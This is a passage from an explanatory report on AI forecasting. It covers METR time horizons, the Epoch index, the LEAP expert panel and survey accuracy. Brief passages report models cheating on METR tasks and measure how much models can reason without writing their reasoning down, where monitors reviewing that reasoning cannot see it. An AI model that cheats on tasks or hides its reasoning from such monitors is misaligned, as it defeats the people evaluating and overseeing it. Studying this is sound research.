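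Good Judgment's case for its forecasters is less convincing. The company cites a *Financial Times* comparison on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. Their Brier score was better than the market's by less than 0.01. A few such successes cannot show that superforecasters have insight that market prices don't reflect.

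In more recent comparisons, people were still forecasting better than AI systems in the first half of 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that the platform's professional forecasters beat AI systems by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments, on questions both groups answered in advance. As of May 2026, the professionals were still ahead of every individual system. Astral Codex Ten reports that humans took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup and an AI system came third, but the contest had only about fifty questions, so the order of the top three could easily be luck. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would fix the problem of the old baseline but would not address Good Judgment's complaint about forecasters working alone.

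This is weak evidence about skill at forecasting AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute lists conflict records, economic and financial data, and Wikipedia as sources for its dataset questions, but no series of AI capability scores. The market questions may include some about AI, since they come from platforms that carry such questions, but the institute's announcement gives no separate score for them. An AI system that matches superforecasters on share prices and elections may still forecast AI poorly, since superforecasters themselves gave the Olympiad gold only a 2.3% chance. It might predict next year's AI better than they did, perhaps because it can read every new paper, but it would have to show this on questions about AI.

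## Trends measured by research institutes

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament could not beat the rule "the trend continues", so the source of the trend matters. METR and Epoch AI do most of the measuring for AI capabilities. METR estimates how long a task AI models can complete, and Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. The hard part of extending these trends is choosing which stretch of the line to extend and noticing when the measurement behind it has stopped working.

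### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because it is hard to tell from a benchmark score what a model could do in practice. Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR starts by hiring people to do the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average, and they work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. METR then runs each model six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve to the results:

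P(success on a task of length t) = σ(a(ln H − ln t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for benchmark scores, and a measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% horizon, because a task of length H makes the bracket zero and the chance of success one half. The 80% horizon is H × 4^(−1/a), which is a quarter of H if a is 1. METR then plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line.

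METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of time-horizon results. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times start each task without prior context, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would probably be quicker.

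Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A forecast of METR's headline number is therefore about self-contained software tasks that a program can score.

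### Which stretch of the line to extend

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The doubling time over the whole period was the same, 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of this speed-up came from changing the tasks, since the doubling times for the two recent periods were 165 and 109 days on the old set.

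If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be H₀ × 2^(t/d). Starting from five hours, a doubling time of seven months gives about 16 hours after a year, and one of four months gives 40. METR's own three estimates spread the forecasts even further:

| Models used | Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours | 66 hours |
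| Since 2023 | 131 days | 35 hours | 239 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 87 hours | 1,511 hours |

All three rows use METR's measurements, and the same person could have produced all of them. The choice of starting year changes the forecast more than the statistical error within a row does. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a one-year forecast of 24 to 53 hours. Depending on the starting year, the forecast ranges from 18 to 87 hours.

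In early 2025, a forecaster could extrapolate either METR's long-run trend, in which time horizons doubled about every seven months, or a faster recent one. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post published in early 2026, notes that METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but had data from only six models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the revised test. Nine months later, a seven-month doubling time would have put the best model at about 2 hours 25 minutes, and a four-month one at 4 hours 45 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The recent trend gave a much better forecast, even though it was based on far fewer models.

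However, part of that recent trend may come from how time horizons are measured. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a constant rate as they get longer for people. He found that they hardly get harder between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs only a little improvement to go from three-minute tasks to half-hour ones, but much more to go from half an hour to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

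The best models happened to cross this easy range in 2024. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, nine months later, was twelve times as long, and Opus 4.5's, nine months after that, was longer again by a factor of a little over five. These are noisy estimates for three models, but the slowdown is what one would expect from Fithian's result. Someone who used only the later nine months would get a doubling time of 3.7 months, still much shorter than seven months. Starting from five hours, they would forecast a horizon of about 47 hours a year later, instead of the 87 in the table's last row.

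Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with allowances for failed attempts, small samples and tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On a logarithmic plot, such an error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. It would still shift a forecast of when models will reach a given horizon by about five months, assuming a four-month doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks look shorter than they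 should, and the horizon has been growing faster than METR reports.

### Where the measurement gave out

The January revision doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the length of the others. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 to the spring of 2026 with each of the three doubling times gives about 9, 11 and 15 hours. All of these fall inside the interval, so the measurement does not show which doubling time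 was right.

More tasks of the wrong length would not have improved METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the model solved 98% of the 82 shortest tasks, so those tasks added almost nothing to the estimate. In a logistic fit, the information that one attempt gives about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.02 for one it solves 98% of the time. The 82 short tasks therefore gave about as much information as six tasks that the model solves half the time, and even less if the steepness of the curve must also be estimated from the data.

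METR's time-horizon estimates can depend heavily on how it scores cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that when METR tested the model in June 2026, the horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The second figure is about 24 times the first, or four and a half doublings, which is a year and a half of AI progress at a four-month doubling time. METR considers the higher figure beyond the range its test can reliably measure, and counting cheating as failure is the natural choice for someone interested in useful work. But a forecasting question that specifies only "METR's estimate" leaves that choice to METR.

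METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes fast progress that is becoming harder to measure. It covers publicly available models and adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Exponential growth has continued on tasks that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

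Models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked them to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The same article reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This suggests that models are improving here too. But a doubling time can't be calculated from such grades, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish.

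The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks people have extrapolated METR's trend well beyond what it can support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI's success at their employees' real work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecaster could correct for a constant gap of that size. It is about five doublings, so at a four-month doubling time, real work would trail the benchmark by a little under two years. More seriously, Naam argues that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. Four months is a short period, and employees probably give harder work to better models, which would hold the measured horizon down. But if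 the gap is widening, METR's doubling time is too short for forecasting real work, whatever the starting point.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index avoids benchmark saturation by putting regularly updated scores on the single scale that Ho and colleagues devised. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the idea to educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. The fit uses no information about dates or compute, so a steady rise over time comes from the scores and is not built into the method.

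A point on the index has no natural meaning, but two models give a sense of the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores about 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores about 150. Growth in the index sped up from 8.2 to 15.5 points a year, according to figures that Tech Jack Solutions attributes to Epoch. A 20-point gain would take nearly two and a half years at the earlier rate and about fifteen months at the later one, which is close to the actual time between the two models.

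Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this acceleration on four measures of capability: Epoch's own index, METR's horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to the early part of each series. It then measured each curve's error in predicting the following months, added one more observation, and repeated the process. This test is useful to forecasters because it measures how well a curve predicts new data rather than how well it fits past data.

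On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and write out intermediate steps before they answer, brought a one-off jump in scores and then growth two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not trained models for those conditions, though there was also little data from before 2024. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Writing and scientific judgement may not have sped up by the same amount.

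Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone can show an acceleration in AI capability. Lewis argues that such a claim needs a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, and that no measure of AI capability has one. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes illustrates the problem well. The objection is weaker against a forecast of the index itself, which only has to predict the index's value next year. It is a strong objection to inferring from the index that "AI is improving twice as fast", as people who cite it often do.

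Models that score high on the index can still fall short of what an employer would want. In November 2026 Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Earlier that month, Epoch changed how it calculates the index. The new version uses a Bayesian model, which combines prior assumptions with the scores to give a range of plausible values for each capability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of publications, gives two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly. Both are improvements, but forecasts of the old index for the end of 2026 may not carry over to the new one if the two versions differ.

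### A forecast that failed within months

*Think Fast*, a 2026 paper, measured time horizons for models that had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Developers check models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, so they want to know how much a model can work out without writing its reasoning down. The paper's median prediction, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, was that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

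In September 2026 the group ran the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes from mathematics problems alone. Even the bottom of the range was above the forecast for 2028, and its middle was close to the forecast for 2030.

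The new estimate is rough, however. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left little data for fitting the curve. On the main set of 31 benchmarks, the horizon came out at 150 minutes. The team thought this implausible, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all ten. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. One commenter asked what evidence justified the assumption, and the reply was that Astra already did badly at some much shorter puzzles, such as sudoku. That is reasonable, but the exact figure still depends on tests nobody has run. With between 1 and 20 imaginary benchmarks of various lengths, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

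The evidence that the forecast failed is stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon. All of those medians are above 7 minutes, as is the 9.2 minutes the team got by dropping the saturated benchmarks. Astra's raw scores, which do not depend on a fitted curve, were also much higher than GPT-5.5's. They rose from 39% to 77% on a set of competition mathematics problems, from 44% to 100% on causal reasoning, and from 28% to 92% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Some of the gain may come from Astra's different prompt, which helped it answer without reasoning. On the 16 benchmarks that still gave a usable horizon individually, Astra's median was only 2 or 3 minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure, but those 16 exclude the tests on which Astra did best.

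The forecasters also started from an imprecise estimate of an existing model. They put GPT-5.5 at 3 minutes, with an interval from under one minute to 62, so the 2028 forecast of 7 minutes was well within the uncertainty about that model. A line drawn through such points can look steady but be of little use for predicting next year. People outside OpenAI also couldn't see that its base models had begun to improve faster in early 2026, because the company didn't publish the record of this until November.

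### Attempts to outguess the trend

If a new training method can change the trend, understanding training methods should help a forecaster improve on simple extrapolation, but it can also lead to overestimates. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, saw fairly good arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, would produce very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August. The best public estimate at the time was GPT-5's, at a little over 2 hours. Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

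*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* used similar knowledge to reach the opposite forecast, that the horizon would go back to doubling about every seven months in 2026 or 2027. It argued that reinforcement learning had grown quickly because it began as a small part of developers' spending on compute, and that once it became a large part, it could grow only as fast as the total. The mechanism is sensible, but so far METR's November update has found continued exponential growth on checkable tasks, and an internal version of Epoch's index at Anthropic rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

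Greenblatt and the post's author had both identified a real cause of progress, but they lacked a good estimate of how large its effect would be and when it would arrive. Published trends contain little information about either. Epoch's two lines have a related weakness for forecasting, because Epoch separated reasoning models from the others in 2026, when everyone knew the distinction mattered. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 had only one line to extend, and would have needed to hear about the new models from someone training them.

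Outsiders can do more to check the measurement itself. Fithian found the flat stretch using statistics and public data, and anyone who counted METR's long tasks in January 2026 could have predicted that the test would soon have too few of them to measure newer models. For forecasts six months or a year ahead, such checks may help more than a theory of what the labs will do next. The slowdown predicted for 2026 or 2027 could still happen in the year that remains.

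## A standing panel of experts: LEAP, 2025 to 2026

Someone extending a trend still has to decide how fast it will continue, and asking many experts can help. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts roughly once a month since June 2025, when it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes how the panel works and reports on its first three surveys, or "waves".

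Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of those waves, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 were AI policy specialists, many of them at think tanks. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Each wave has five or six questions. For numerical forecasts, panelists typically give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and they explain their reasoning in writing. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and awards prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes.

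### Why a panel can compare occupations

Most earlier surveys of AI experts covered authors at machine-learning conferences, usually only once. If a separate survey found economists more sceptical, the difference might come from their profession, the wording of the questions, or a major model release between the two surveys. The institute asks every group the same questions over the same few weeks, with the same background information and resolution rules. It also repeats some questions later, so it can tell whether experts have changed their minds or different experts have replied.

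Uneven response is still a problem. Of the 1,640 industry staff on the institute's list, 57 (3.5%) took part, compared with 8% to 11% for the other three occupations. The rest of the industry group came from recommendations or the academic lists. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people the institute wanted to represent but 8% of those who answered. The institute gives under-represented groups more weight, which hardly changes the results. But weighting can't recover the views of lab employees who are too busy or too worried about confidentiality to answer, if they know different things from the colleagues who do.

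The shared background information can also mislead every group at once. When the institute asked how many American work hours generative AI would assist, it told everyone that the current figure was 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The low starting figure may have pulled down every group's median.

### A five-year coding forecast

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the best score any AI model would reach on the benchmark's hard section. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

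This apparent error of about five years was on a tiny test. According to a note beneath the institute's post, the hard section had 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, the best four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's forecast amounted to the record rising from one problem to about two in 2026 and to five by the end of 2030.

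With only 15 problems, luck matters a good deal. A model that solves 14% of these problems on average would get five or more right about 5% of the time. The question was also about the best score by any model, so one lucky run among many could set the record. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher even if models do worse on later sets of problems. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore at least 19 points too low, but the result is much weaker evidence that the experts misjudged AI's programming ability by five years.

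Some panelists had expected much more. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

### METR's 80% time horizon

METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked how long the best one would be by the end of the year, and when one would reach eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these medians:

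| | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts'.

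The forecasts were low because the panelists assumed slow growth. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months over the eight months that remained in 2026. That was METR's long-run trend, which had already predicted too little progress in 2025. METR's doubling time for models released since 2023, 131 days, would have given 5.8 hours, assuming that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. Most panelists probably didn't do this calculation, but their median matches what they would have got by extrapolating the long-run trend instead of the faster recent one.

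The question stays open until the end of December. Developers have released stronger models since May, so the final figure will probably be above both medians. However, METR warns that it measures some models late and skips others, and only models it has measured can count. The Mythos figure is fairly reliable by METR's standards, because the test has many more tasks of around three hours than of 16 hours or more, the length needed to measure the model's 50% horizon.

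The experts' two forecasts are also hard to reconcile. If the horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it will reach eight hours after only 1.2 more doublings. For that to take until 2030, the doubling time would have to lengthen from seven months to between two and a half and just over three years. Some experts may have expected a slowdown or doubted that METR's test would last, and others may not have noticed the conflict. The forecasts are also medians from two separate questions, so together they may not describe any one person's view. Extrapolating from the Mythos result with a seven-month doubling time gives eight hours in early 2027.

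### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, the institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The experts' answers in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), and the last column gives the forecasts of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, from its interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

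| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 80% |

On 20 November 2026, fourteen months after the survey closed, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining problems. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

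So AI had substantially helped to solve a Millennium Prize problem more than a year before the first of the three dates. The forecasting question may still resolve "no" for 2027, because it requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. If AI only assisted, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original, important and probably not something people could have produced without it. The proof seems likely to pass the panel's test, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

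The Clay Institute's rules are the greater obstacle. It recognises a solution only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland worked out that a "yes" for 2027 would need a published solution by the end of 2025, so he lowered his forecast to 2%. On his reading, the Riemann proof came almost a year too late. But the question's criteria mention only a report that a solution has been found, not the prize, so a news item from the Clay Institute might be enough.

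The median expert's forecast of 10% will receive a Brier score of 0.01 if the question resolves "no" and 0.81 if it resolves "yes". Neither score would be much evidence of how well the experts understood AI. The 2030 question could also resolve either way, because the only prize awarded so far came more than seven years after the solution was published. A similar delay would push recognition of the Riemann proof well past 2030.

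The written explanations are more useful here than the probabilities. Many panelists with low forecasts cited the two-year rule, and the proof doesn't refute their reasoning. Others doubted that AI could do the work. One mathematician wrote that AI's new results "would be very easy for top working mathematicians" and that it seemed unable to do creative mathematics of this kind. The mathematician used this judgement of 2025's AI to support a low forecast, but 14 months later AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A panelist on the other side named the Riemann hypothesis as one of the problems best suited to exploration with AI.

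Mayland's 40% for 2030 rested mainly on a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might need another year or year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Riemann proof came from a different company and solved a different problem, so it doesn't settle whether Hassabis was right about DeepMind's work.

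A stricter question on another platform suggests how much the wording matters. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Because Alpöge guided Claude's approach, the Riemann proof probably won't settle that question even after a journal publishes it.

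### Where the groups differed

In the first three waves, experts' occupations made little difference to their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of the four expert groups on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The panel's forecasts gave little support to economists' reputation as AI sceptics or company staff's reputation as enthusiasts.

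However, moderate differences could have gone undetected. With about 60 people per group, as in Wave 2, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups if their averages are roughly half a standard deviation apart. "Industry" is also a broad category. Only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so staff at the frontier labs could hold quite different views without moving the industry median very far.

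Superforecasters differed from the experts more often. They expected less progress on 26% of the 68 forecasts and more on 4%, with no significant difference on the rest. One of the largest gaps was over the adoption of driverless cars, which the median expert expected to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030 and the median superforecaster expected to provide 8%. Mayland, whose own forecast was 17.3%, suspected that experts paid too little attention to regulation and physical obstacles in the short run. Drug discovery was the main area where superforecasters expected more progress. They expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

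By the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did on some questions about capability. They expected an eight-hour horizon two years earlier than the experts did. Their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. The institute had also described them as bullish about AI's prospects on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to that word and argues that the full survey report is more nuanced than the institute's summary.

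### Revisions between Waves 1 and 8

The best evidence that superforecasters changed their minds comes from a question that the institute asked in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. Panelists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on the "technological Richter scale", devised by the forecaster and writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. These are the average expected levels among people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

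| | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. In Wave 1, superforecasters most often chose a technology of the decade as the likeliest outcome. By Wave 8, they most often chose a technology of the century, which experts also favoured more strongly than before.

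The revision was less uniform than the averages suggest. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, but 11% lowered it by more than one. The panel expected a larger impact in 2040 but was not bold about the next few months. Its median forecasts for METR's horizon, also from Wave 8, followed the old seven-month trend.

### A percentage that was not a probability

One of the headline results from Wave 1 was misleading. The institute had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The average answer was 23%, but in the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. They used this figure to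 argue that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

The answers to these two questions can be very different. Suppose a panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. She answers 23%, although she gives the rapid scenario no chance. Another panelist thinks there is a 69% chance that the vote will split almost evenly three ways, with "rapid" just ahead, and that otherwise nobody will choose it. She also answers 23%, because a third of 69% is 23%. The average answer is therefore very weak evidence of how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

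Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the problem within days. The blogger titotal published a detailed explanation, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised both the paper and its announcement, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The original answers can still be used as forecasts of a vote in 2030.

In Wave 8 the institute worded its AGI question more carefully, asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This is a single event that either happens or doesn't, so the median answer of 80% really is a probability. It is still a forecast of what experts will think, though, and not directly of what AI will be able to do.

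### Accuracy by occupation

Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the accuracy of the four occupations as questions resolve. The institute's reports on the later waves compare the groups' predictions but give no accuracy scores by occupation. LEAP therefore provides no basis yet for trusting computer scientists, economists or superforecasters over one another about next year's AI.

It may take years to provide one. Three years of monthly surveys would produce about 200 questions, too few to reliably detect a small difference in accuracy. Many of LEAP's questions don't resolve until 2030 or 2040, and many have little to do with capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime, for example, and its report on the next wave, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers AI's possible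 benefits. If two occupations keep giving nearly the same median forecasts, those medians will earn nearly the same scores, however many questions resolve.

The panel is more likely to identify good individual forecasters. Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' probability distributions and split the total variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

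Across all the questions that allowed this breakdown, experts' stated uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for 49% of the total, and disagreement between experts accounted for 51%. Experts disagree a great deal, but mostly with others in their own profession. A panelist's record on resolved questions should eventually be a better reason to trust her forecasts than her job title.

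## Forecasters who follow AI closely: the AI Digest survey and AI 2027

The tournaments and panels above chose most of their members for a forecasting record or a job in a relevant field. Many other people forecast AI because they follow it closely, reading the papers, trying each new model and arguing about what will come next. Two of their forecasts are now old enough to check: a survey in which hundreds of them predicted the events of 2025, and *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by a small team.

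### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It worked with the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) say they recruited respondents through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. Some well-known AI researchers also shared their forecasts, which may have brought in their followers. After filtering, 421 respondents remained.

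Most respondents were fairly new to the field. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. LEAP's experts, answering a differently worded question in 2026, gave 2050 as their median date for AGI.

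In five questions, forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on a benchmark by the end of 2025. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches an expert's solution. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld tests everyday computer use, and FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems.

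| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The later figures are the ones OpenAI reported for its o3 model, which it announced while the survey was open.

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low on OSWorld and 20 too low on Cybench. These forecasts were much better than those in Steinhardt's contest, where the first MATH and MMLU scores fell far outside the forecasters' ranges. Between 127 and 149 respondents also gave an optional 80% interval on each benchmark. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the outcome, very close to the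 80% expected from perfect calibration. Respondents who gave intervals may have been more careful than the rest.

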